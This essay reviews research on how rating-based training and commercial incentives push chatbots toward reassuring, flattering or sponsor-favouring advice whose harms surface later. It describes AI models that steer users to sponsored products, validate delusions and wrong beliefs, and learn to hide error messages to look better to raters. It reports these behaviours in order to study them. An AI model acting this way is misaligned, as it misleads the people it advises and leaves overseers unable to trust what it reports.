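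The experiments show that the stated objective can matter far more than the market rules, whereas the standard model assumes the reverse. The figures do not measure how often a chatbot misleads people who ask about their health. The prompts told the models to act as participants and find a strategy for the game, and called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B". A model that bluffs well in a game may still be an honest adviser. The models also received their objective as an instruction, whereas RLHF would have built it in through training.

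### Where the comparison breaks down

A mechanic with a bad habit harms the customers of one garage, and drivers can hope to find one of the many honest mechanics instead. The users of one AI model all get the same tendencies, except where the model adapts to the user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, so even a small bias in how the model weighs reassurance against warning reaches a very large number of people.

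Scale also helps with detection. Developers can keep the conversations and put the same questions to a new model before releasing it. At Meta, Han and colleagues ran ten models through a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and scored the answers with their reward model. The scores correlated at 0.95 with later changes in the rate of hearts from real users. A developer can repeat a test of this size for every update, which no researcher could do with the dentists in Zurich. But the Meta test predicted hearts, and a test for undertreatment would still need prompts with a known right answer.

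Second opinions are also easier to get from chatbots. A driver who doubts a mechanic has to take the car elsewhere and perhaps pay for another inspection, while a chatbot user can paste the question into a rival product in seconds. If the two chatbots disagree, the user still has to decide which is right, and they may agree because their developers trained them on similar ratings.

The biggest difference between a chatbot and a human expert is that a developer can change the chatbot's goals. OpenAI reversed a change in its model's behaviour in about a day, whereas regulators cannot change a dentist's attitude to patients. But users know less about a chatbot's incentives than drivers know about a garage's. A driver can at least compare the prices of two repairs, while nobody outside the company can look up how much training rewarded reassuring answers.

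Erlei also tested what happens when customers know the model's objective. Human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective, and most did. Without liability or verifiability, 80 percent of customers approached an expert when they could see the chosen objective, compared with 66 percent when they could not. With disclosure, the share of experts who picked a selfish model fell from 53 to 11 percent, and the share who picked one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent. However, experts earned the most when all the models were selfish and customers did not know it. Disclosure worked because the experimenter guaranteed that it was true. A real company's statement about its training would need some outside check to be as credible.

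### Advertising, commissions and subscriptions

Training accidentally gives the AI a motive to seek approval. A developer can also have a financial interest in the advice, for instance when a hotel pays to appear in it. One recommendation then earns the developer more than another, as in the original model with its unequal margins. An instruction in the system prompt is enough to make the AI favor that hotel, without further training.

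Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined how models handle such conflicts. In one test, they gave models a mild instruction to favour a sponsor and a choice between a cheap flight and the sponsor's, which cost nearly twice as much. According to the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

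People often follow such recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. The share was 26.8 percent with a chatbot that also placed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 percent with a chatbot told to promote them. When a warning and a "Sponsored" label were added, it was 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one in six reported noticing any bias.

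Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them toward sponsored books. Satisfaction ratings would therefore not have alerted the developer to the steering. It is less clear whether the steering harmed anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and most readers who had chosen to keep their book instead of taking a dollar still wanted it after learning of the sponsorship.

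Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, removed this doubt by using a choice with a right answer. Investors decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then picked one of two providers. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while provider B took 6 units and 3 percent. If x is the payment, the investor's final sum is proportional to

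$$A: (x - 2) \times 0.91 \qquad B: (x - 6) \times 0.97$$

For a payment of 100, this gives 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B, so B is better. For a payment of 45, A is better, with 39.1 against 37.8. The funds tracked the same index, so market returns multiplied both sums equally and could not change which was larger. Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better provider. The advisers were randomly assigned a provider to promote.

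| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87 | 34 |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90 | 35 |
| Paid lay adviser | 80 | 49 |
| Paid financial professional | 82 | 38 |

The figures are the percentages of investors who ended up with the better provider. The same model, GPT-5 mini, identified the better provider in 99 percent of test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally, so lack of skill cannot explain the harm. Competent investors were harmed too. Among those who invested more than 66 units per period, 88 percent chose correctly on their own, but fewer than half did after talking to a chatbot that promoted the worse provider. With real savings, an investor in the worse fund might never notice, since the balance could still grow every year.

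Disclosure had no effect here, although it had worked well in Erlei's market. One reason may be that Erlei's customers could switch to an expert with a better objective. Greubel and colleagues' investors had no other adviser, and they knew that somebody stood to gain from their choice but not which provider would pay the bonus. This does not explain the book experiment, where labels marked the sponsored titles and readers could pick others.

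Asking for a comparison may protect users better than reading a label. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. It found that adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's prompt removed the sponsor's advantage in all twelve, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful, since comparing prices and features does not help in that case.

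*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have both said sponsored content should stay separate from ordinary answers and should not influence them. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. In the paper's economic model, however, advertising makes answers worse but also helps pay for better ones, so a cap on advertising gives the platform less reason to invest in quality.

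A developer that sells subscriptions doesn't need a sponsor, but it has a reason to keep users coming back. This motive is hard to separate from the motive to win their approval. Meta's researchers chose the heart emoji partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher went with 8 percent higher odds of being active then. The correlation does not prove that pleasing answers cause people to stay, but a company that depends on renewals has reason to act as if they do.

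## Why does a rating given before the outcome reward the wrong advice?

Even a developer with no sponsors and no subscriptions to sell would have a problem with early ratings, because a sincere user can prefer the answer that is worse for her. Suppose the chatbot can give the woman with the new headache either a reassuring answer, which blames stress and suggests rest, or a cautious one, which tells her to see a doctor this week.

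Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the relief she gets from the reassuring answer has a value of 1. There is a 5 percent chance that the headache is an early sign of something serious, in which case resting delays her treatment and does her 40 units of harm. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the reassuring answer has an expected value of 1 − 2 = −1. The cautious answer spoils her evening and requires an appointment, but it prevents that loss and has an overall value of 0.6.

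### What an answer is worth and what a rating measures

The value of an answer a is its immediate value plus its later consequences:

$$\text{value}(a) = v_0(a) + \sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^t \, E[v_t(a)]$$

Here v₀ is the immediate value, vₜ is the gain or loss t periods later, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later periods less weight. (The 40 in the example already includes the discount.) Someone who rates the answer straight away has to guess the second part:

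$$\text{rating}(a) = v_0(a) + \sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^t \, E_{\text{rater}}[v_t(a)]$$

If the woman does not think of the risk at all, her guess is zero, and she rates the reassuring answer at 1 and the cautious one at 0.6.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define this guess more precisely. They start counting when the conversation ends, so the immediate value drops out, and they distinguish two estimates of what follows:

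$$\text{foresight value} = \sum_s b(s)\, U(s) \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s P(s)\, U(s)$$

Each s is a possible state of the world, such as a harmless headache or a serious one. U(s) is how well things will go for the user in that state, given how she is now likely to act. The two estimates differ only in their probabilities. The foresight value uses b(s), the probability the rater assigns to s after reading the answer. The hindsight value uses P(s), which comes from a model of the world that the answer cannot influence. For the reassuring answer, the hindsight value is −2, but the foresight value is 0 if the rater has not thought of the risk.

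Liang and colleagues argue that an answer should change the predicted outcome only through what the user does next. Reassurance may keep the woman at home, which does affect her prospects. It can also make her think the headache is less likely to be serious, which raises her foresight value without changing the actual likelihood. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic. Her optimism does not raise the hindsight value, even if the model used to calculate it is inaccurate. If that model put the risk at 2 percent instead of 5, the reassuring answer would score 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, still below the cautious answer's 0.6.

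Raters who actually wait for the consequences have to wait long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that after a rater has seen N periods of consequences, the remaining error is at most γ to the power N + 1 times the largest difference that all periods together could make. With monthly periods and a γ of 0.99, this limit is 88 percent of that difference after one year and 30 percent after ten. These are worst cases, since most advice has most of its effect sooner. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0, which fits the complaint by Gebreegziabher and colleagues that current methods are "shallow in time".

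An experiment with AI judges gives some idea of how much later information changes a verdict. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), the judges scored 2,849 actions that AI agents had taken during long tasks. Showing one judge the immediate result of each action moved the actions by an average of 1.95 places in its rankings. Showing it the rest of the task moved them by 3.30 places. The new rankings were not necessarily better, and the judges were scoring steps in a task rather than advice to a person.

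### Why more raters do not help

Raters make mistakes for many reasons, such as tiredness or a misread sentence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. This noise averages out because raters err in opposite directions. Failing to foresee a loss is a bias because it moves everyone's ratings in the same direction.

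The formula given earlier for turning two scores into a choice is called the Bradley-Terry model. With scores of 1 and 0.6, it implies that raters prefer the reassuring answer about 60 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 comparisons, the observed share will usually fall between 50 and 70 percent. In a sample of a million, it will usually fall between 59.8 and 60.0 percent. If the raters knew the true values, −1 and 0.6, the share would be 17 percent. Adding raters makes the developer's estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 17 percent.

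*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. Averaging over more samples reduces the variance but does not remove a systematic error in the reward. The paper also finds that when even the most expensive ratings would contain some noise, a developer may do best to buy many of the cheapest ones. That advice assumes the errors average to zero, so it fails when the raters share a blind spot.

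### How training widens the gap

A 60 percent preference does no harm in an untrained model. If the model gives each answer half the time, its advice is worth −0.2 on average, regardless of how the raters judge it.

Training usually maximises the predicted rating minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem, which for two answers is

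$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\,(\text{rating gap}) / (\text{penalty strength})}$$

With a gap of 0.4 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55. Even odds become 55 to 1, so the trained model gives the reassuring answer about 98 percent of the time. The average value of its advice falls to −0.97. With a penalty strength of 1, the model would give the reassuring answer 60 percent of the time. The formula describes ideal training of a model that can learn any behaviour, and real training only approximates it.

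The effect also depends on how often the untrained model gave the reassuring answer. If it did so once in 1,000 times, the same multiplier would raise the rate to only about 5 percent.

Shapira and colleagues tested this mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement where the reward model favoured agreement, and less where it favoured correction. Selecting for high scores therefore makes replies worse where the reward model favours the wrong answer. A rater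 could have caught these errors by looking up the answer, but can't look up a loss that hasn't happened yet.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the headache example, subtracting 0.4 from the reassuring answer's score would keep the answer at its original 50 percent, and subtracting 2 would make the score correct. But the developer would first have to know which answers lead to unforeseen losses and how large those losses are.

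Good results on other requests can hide the damage. Suppose only one request in ten involves the delayed risk, and in the other nine the reassuring answer really is worth 1. Training then raises the average value of the advice from 0.70 to 0.80, while users with the risky requests fare much worse than before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a reward until the true result is worse than the original model's. This training run doesn't meet that definition, because the average value rose.

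The definition also requires the reward to correlate with true value on the original model's behaviour. That gives limited protection, because training can favour answers the original model almost never wrote, and the correlation may not hold for those answers. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train for the worst reward function consistent with a given correlation, which improved worst-case results in several test environments. To use this method for advice, a developer would need to know how closely ratings track true value, including losses nobody has recorded.

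### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account. In its model, a rater compares two sequences of events but observes only part of each. The rater forms beliefs about the rest and tends to choose the sequence with the higher expected value, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer trains the AI as if the rater had seen everything.

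Their first result is that, even with unlimited comparisons, this training favours whatever looks best to the rater. It holds when the same events always produce the same observations. The second result concerns cases where the best-looking behaviour and the truly best behaviour are different. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the best-looking one must then show at least one of two faults:

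- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the behaviour by more, and it looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the behaviour by less, but its true value is lower.

In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If users take a clean log as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide its failures. In another example, users suspect that a silent log means the assistant skipped a step, so it learns to print a long log that they would rather not read.

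These results concern events during the task, and Liang and colleagues object that they leave out what happens to the user afterwards. It seems reasonable to extend the model by treating the future as further events that the rater does not see, although Lang and colleagues do not do this. The reassuring answer is then a case of deceptive inflation, which by definition does not require an intention to deceive. A rater unaware of the risk overestimates the reassuring answer by 2 on average, and it looks better than the cautious answer by 0.4. Overjustification would resemble overtreatment. For example, an assistant might answer a simple question with a page of sources and caveats because users distrust short answers.

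Real people do not calculate expected values this precisely, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model. They also assume that the rater does not know how the AI generally behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew both how the AI behaves and how the world responds would give correct ratings on average without observing anything. In the headache example, such a rater would know that 5 in every 100 women who get the reassuring answer come to harm.

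A developer can correct for raters' mistaken estimate of a risk only if the raters considered the risk at all. Suppose they think it is 1 percent. They subtract 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 from the reassuring answer's immediate value of 1, rate both answers at 0.6, and choose each equally often. A developer who knows the immediate values and the raters' estimate can divide 0.4 by 1 percent to recover the loss of 40, then use the real risk of 5 percent to calculate the correct value, 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1. If the raters never thought of the risk, their ratings would be the same whether the loss was 40 or 4,000, so the developer could not calculate the loss from them.

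Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undetermined, and show that it can remain even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the raters' beliefs. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed, taking the raters' beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three, though one of those successes was luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in what the developer assumes about the raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the result.

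Nobody has beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, the broader properties of an event that people care about. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding it. A developer who knew about this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping, which is what the raters wanted.

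In theoretical work, Lang and Forré prove that this method can recover the raters' values completely if their beliefs about what they observe are varied enough to cover every possible combination of features. The developer does not need to know the exact beliefs, only to have a model flexible enough to include them, which Lang and Forré suggest building from a large AI model. For advice, the method would separate how bad a missed diagnosis is from how often the advice leads to one. Raters can help answer the first question, but the developer has to answer the second from other sources.

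### How a loss escapes the ratings

Lateness is only one of the ways in which a loss can go missing.

| Why the rating misses the loss | Example | Would asking the same user later help? |
|---|---|---|
| It comes after the rating | A scan in the spring shows what the headache was | Yes |
| The user does not trace it to the advice | Doctors treat the illness, but she never learns that an earlier visit would have helped | No |
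| The user never returns | She is too ill to answer, or has switched to another chatbot | No, because she gives no second rating |
| Someone else suffers it | A landlord skips a boiler check on a chatbot's advice, and the tenant breathes the fumes | Only if the landlord finds out and cares |
| It is too rare to show | A combination of medicines injures one user in 10,000 | Only with a very large number of users |

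Users who never return can reverse a comparison between two answers, even when everyone else responds honestly. Of 1,000 women who follow the reassuring answer, about 50 suffer the loss. If all 1,000 report back, the reassuring answer's average value is −1. If only the 950 who stayed well reply, its average is 1, and it beats the cautious answer again. The cautious answer comes out ahead only if at least 10 of the 50 harmed women also reply. The total number of replies matters less than whether harmed users are much less likely to reply than the rest.

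Even a perfect hindsight rating can leave out harm to other people, because Liang and colleagues define utility as the user's own. The landlord could still prefer the advice that saved him money, since the tenant's injury counts only as far as it affects the landlord, through a lawsuit or guilt.

Rare losses can matter as much as common ones. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 20,000 has the same expected loss as the 5 percent chance of losing 40. But a developer who followed up 1,000 users would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no injuries at all. The developer would need to follow up about 30,000 users to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and could not tell from a single injury whether the advice had caused it.

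### Can trained raters foresee the harm?

One reply is that developers should train raters and give them better guidelines. This could work even if raters foresee only part of the loss. If they foresee a share f of it, they rate the reassuring answer at 1 − 2f, which is below 0.6 when f is more than a fifth.

| Share of expected loss foreseen | Raters who prefer the reassuring answer | Trained model gives it | Average value of the advice |
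|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% | −0.97 |
| 10% | 55% | 88% | −0.81 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | −0.20 |
| 30% | 45% | 12% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 17% | almost never | 0.60 |

Just above the threshold, a small improvement in foresight makes a large difference, because training amplifies correct preferences as well as mistaken ones. The threshold is the difference in immediate value divided by the expected loss, here 0.4 ÷ 2, or 20 percent. Moderate harms require better foresight than large ones. If the expected loss were 0.5 instead of 2, the cautious answer would still be better, but raters would have to foresee 80 percent of the loss to prefer it.

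Guidelines work well when they tell raters what to look for in the text. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted clinicians to write seven yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies to simulated users with psychosis, including whether a reply validated the user's delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help. Two raters answered the questions for 64 replies and agreed well (kappa 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They did not have to predict what would happen to users, because the clinicians had already decided which features were dangerous. Their agreement shows that people can identify those features reliably, but it does not test whether the clinicians were right that they are dangerous.

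Agreement was much worse when the raters had to judge the danger themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to practise applying it. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, and counted anything below 0.40 as poor. The coefficient ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight rating scales.

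Two of those scales asked the psychiatrists to forecast how likely the reply was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. These scales scored 0.16 and 0.19, two of the three lowest results. The likelihood and severity ratings also had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely separated a small risk of disaster from a large risk of something minor. In the headache example, they would have to estimate the 5 percent and the 40 separately. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide and hallucinations than on replies about attention deficit disorder.

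Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different standards. One first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, another considered whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third wanted an explicit reminder that the chatbot was not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger pool of raters would not resolve such differences. The study had only three raters, and if the replies were of similar quality, that would also have lowered the coefficient. But even if the raters had agreed perfectly, their forecasts could still have been wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians who could examine their patients, not just read a few lines of text, predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

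Trained raters can therefore foresee harm when earlier cases have shown that the advice causes it and the warning sign is visible in the conversation. Advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide meets both conditions, because doctors have long known what bromide does and a guideline can name it. In Suzy's pension case, raters can't see the warning sign if she never mentions her spouse's health. They also can't foresee harm from a new kind of advice, however well they know their field, because there are no earlier cases.

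Raters also have to make assumptions about what happens next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. Assumptions about the user could affect ratings of advice in a similar way. A rater may accept the reassuring answer because they assume the woman will see a doctor if the headache gets worse, while she believes the chatbot and stays at home.

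Training the model can also weaken the foresight that guidelines give raters. Suppose trained raters foresee 30 percent of the loss from the reassuring answer and rate it at 0.4, below the cautious answer. The model may sometimes add a confident explanation of why such headaches are nearly always harmless. If raters foresee only 10 percent of the loss from this version, they rate it at 0.8, and training makes it more common. A developer measuring how well raters foresee harm should therefore test them on the trained model's answers, because training has favoured the answers that worry them least.

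## What happens to people after they follow AI advice?

The headache example used invented numbers. To get real ones, researchers have to find out what people did after the conversation and how it turned out. In a British trial with more than 2,000 participants, about three quarters followed a chatbot's advice. Two to three weeks later they felt no better or worse than people who had chatted with it about a hobby.

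### The British trial

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran the trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They randomly assigned 2,302 adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with a May 2024 release of GPT-4o, about a year older than the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. In eight versions, participants discussed a problem with health, work or relationships. These versions differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for specific steps, and whether the model received personal information about the participant. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby.

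About 95 percent of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice. Giving the model personal information raised this rate from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, while the other two variations made no clear difference. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5 percent of the hobby group said they had followed them.

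The rate at which participants followed advice did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. The researchers had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time, even though they could have walked away without losing anything. They were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, but they still followed it 62 percent of the time for the most serious ones.

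The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep, work and physical symptoms. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. In every condition, roughly 6 to 8 percent of people had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

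The hobby group was essential for interpreting the second survey. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not, and their well-being improved more. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same one-point difference and at least as large an improvement in well-being. Perhaps acting on any plan lifts people's mood, or perhaps people already motivated to change were more likely to follow advice and to feel better. A developer who surveyed only the people who had discussed a problem would probably have concluded that the advice worked. Participants could report Y₁, how they felt after following the advice, but estimating Y₀, how they would have felt without it, required a comparison group.

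### What the trial could not detect

The participants received safer advice than ordinary users would. The researchers had trained a filter on about 6,300 examples graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, and whenever it flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote another. A later review of the flagged replies found that those with potentially harmful advice made up 0.09 percent of all the model's messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

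The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens to people who follow advice that an expert would recognise as dangerous. The count of 22 also excludes anything the filter missed, because reviewers checked only what it flagged. The experts who graded the training examples often disagreed (kappa between 0.11 and 0.35), so the researchers dropped the least reliable graders and the most disputed examples. A filter trained on the remaining examples would be best at catching clear cases. It would probably miss an answer about Suzy's pension that sounded sensible but left out her spouse's health.

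Three weeks is long enough for a talk with a manager to go badly, but Suzy's higher Medicare premium would arrive two years later. Even a loss that had already happened would have affected the results only if it changed how the person felt. Each participant also had only one conversation, usually about a fairly minor problem, so the results may not apply to people in crisis or those who consult a chatbot every day.

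A small group of people could also have been badly harmed without noticeably changing the averages. Roughly 1,950 people from the advice groups and 240 from the hobby group completed the second survey. If 7 percent of the hobby group and 9 percent of the advice groups got worse, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the advice caused it, one person in 50 was harmed. The trial is good evidence against a large drop in the average user's mood within three weeks, but weak evidence about uncommon harms.

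### Users who came back to complain

Another approach is to look for signs of harm in existing conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment. This happens when a conversation makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

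A transcript rarely contains enough information to establish any of this, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. A conversation had severe potential for reality distortion if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a government plot. It had severe potential for value judgment distortion if the user systematically left moral judgments to the chatbot, and for action distortion if the user handed over decisions in many areas of life.

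Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

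The researchers then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares each group's thumbs-up rate with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment distortion | Above average | Below average |
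| Action distortion | Above average | Below average |

The bottom row is consistent with users liking the advice at first and marking it down once it fails. In a typical case, a user sent a former partner a message that Claude had drafted, the message made things worse, and the user came back to say "it wasn't me". But the result is partly circular, because the researchers counted regret as one sign that a distortion had happened. Each user also saw only one answer, and might have liked a more cautious one even better.

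Reality distortion is more worrying for anyone who hopes later ratings will solve the problem. Some users appeared to act on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them kept those beliefs and continued to rate the conversations favourably. They had already begun to suffer losses but did not see the advice as the cause.

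The researchers looked for these signs within single conversations and did not link a user's chats to each other or to anything outside them, so they could detect a bad outcome only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. They would miss anyone who complained to a friend instead or never worked out what went wrong. Signs that a user's beliefs had been distorted appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that their actions had been distorted appeared in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates. The method is also more likely to detect harms that arrive quickly. An angry reply to a text message may come within minutes, while the chat is still open, but the harm from bad pension advice may take twenty years to appear, and few people will return to the same chat to report it.

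The researchers also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that scored highest with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would have suggested an increase, so the reward model's other criteria may have offset the effect, though they did not reverse it.

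Advice can have the potential to disempower people without being likely to harm them. In one of the paper's examples, a user with a report due at five o'clock had not eaten by one and asked the chatbot to decide what to do. Two answers both recommended eating first, which few people would later regret being told. The reward model gave 0.84 to the answer that simply told the user what to do, which counted as disempowering, and −0.14 to the one that also asked which option sounded more doable.

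### Flattering advice

Experiments can show what happens when only the advice changes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. When Reddit users had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

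In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of their behaviour. Compared with the other group, people whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated its answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it. They were also 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

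The researchers asked about these intentions straight after the chat and did not check who apologised. They heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but people often took them as approval. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. If the flattery caused harm, part of it fell on the other person in the quarrel, who gave no ratings.

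Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and a longer follow-up. Their main experiment included 1,364 American adults. Those in the AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. The team chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

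People found the flattering chatbot more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice, and these differences lasted throughout the three weeks. But over the same period, its users were less satisfied with their social life than users of the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A developer who collected a rating after every session would have had twelve from each user, and nearly all of them would have favoured the chatbot with the worse result.

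The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory. They found no difference in the time people spent with others, in their intellectual humility or in their emotional well-being. A fourth group used no chatbot but did not answer the weekly questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the flattering chatbot left people less satisfied than having none.

People with the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seemed less satisfying by comparison. If so, a user who found an evening with friends slightly duller than usual would have no reason to blame the chatbot. The study detected the effect only by comparing randomly assigned groups.

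In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say theirs gave the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only which chatbot people picked couldn't tell whether they picked it for its advice or because they felt it understood them.

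### Students who later work alone

Delayed effects of AI help are unusually easy to measure in education, because students eventually sit an exam without the AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues had high-school students practise mathematics with a largely unrestricted AI assistant, with an AI tutor that had safeguards based on teachers' advice, or without AI. Access to AI improved students' results during practice. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted assistant did worse than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards reduced this loss, but students who had them still did no better than the group without AI.

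A developer judging the assistant by practice results would have considered it a success. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports a milder version of the same gap between assisted and unassisted work. In an experiment with 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs, access to an AI tutor improved their homework but had no significant effect on their exams.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger set of records. It covers 3.2 million learning sessions on ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where Cosyn and Kurd-Misto work. The study compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning the word problems fell by 26.9 percent among college students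 and 31.3 percent among high-school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. Placement tests indicated that students had also learned less. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the evidence that AI caused the changes depends on the comparison between the two types of problem.

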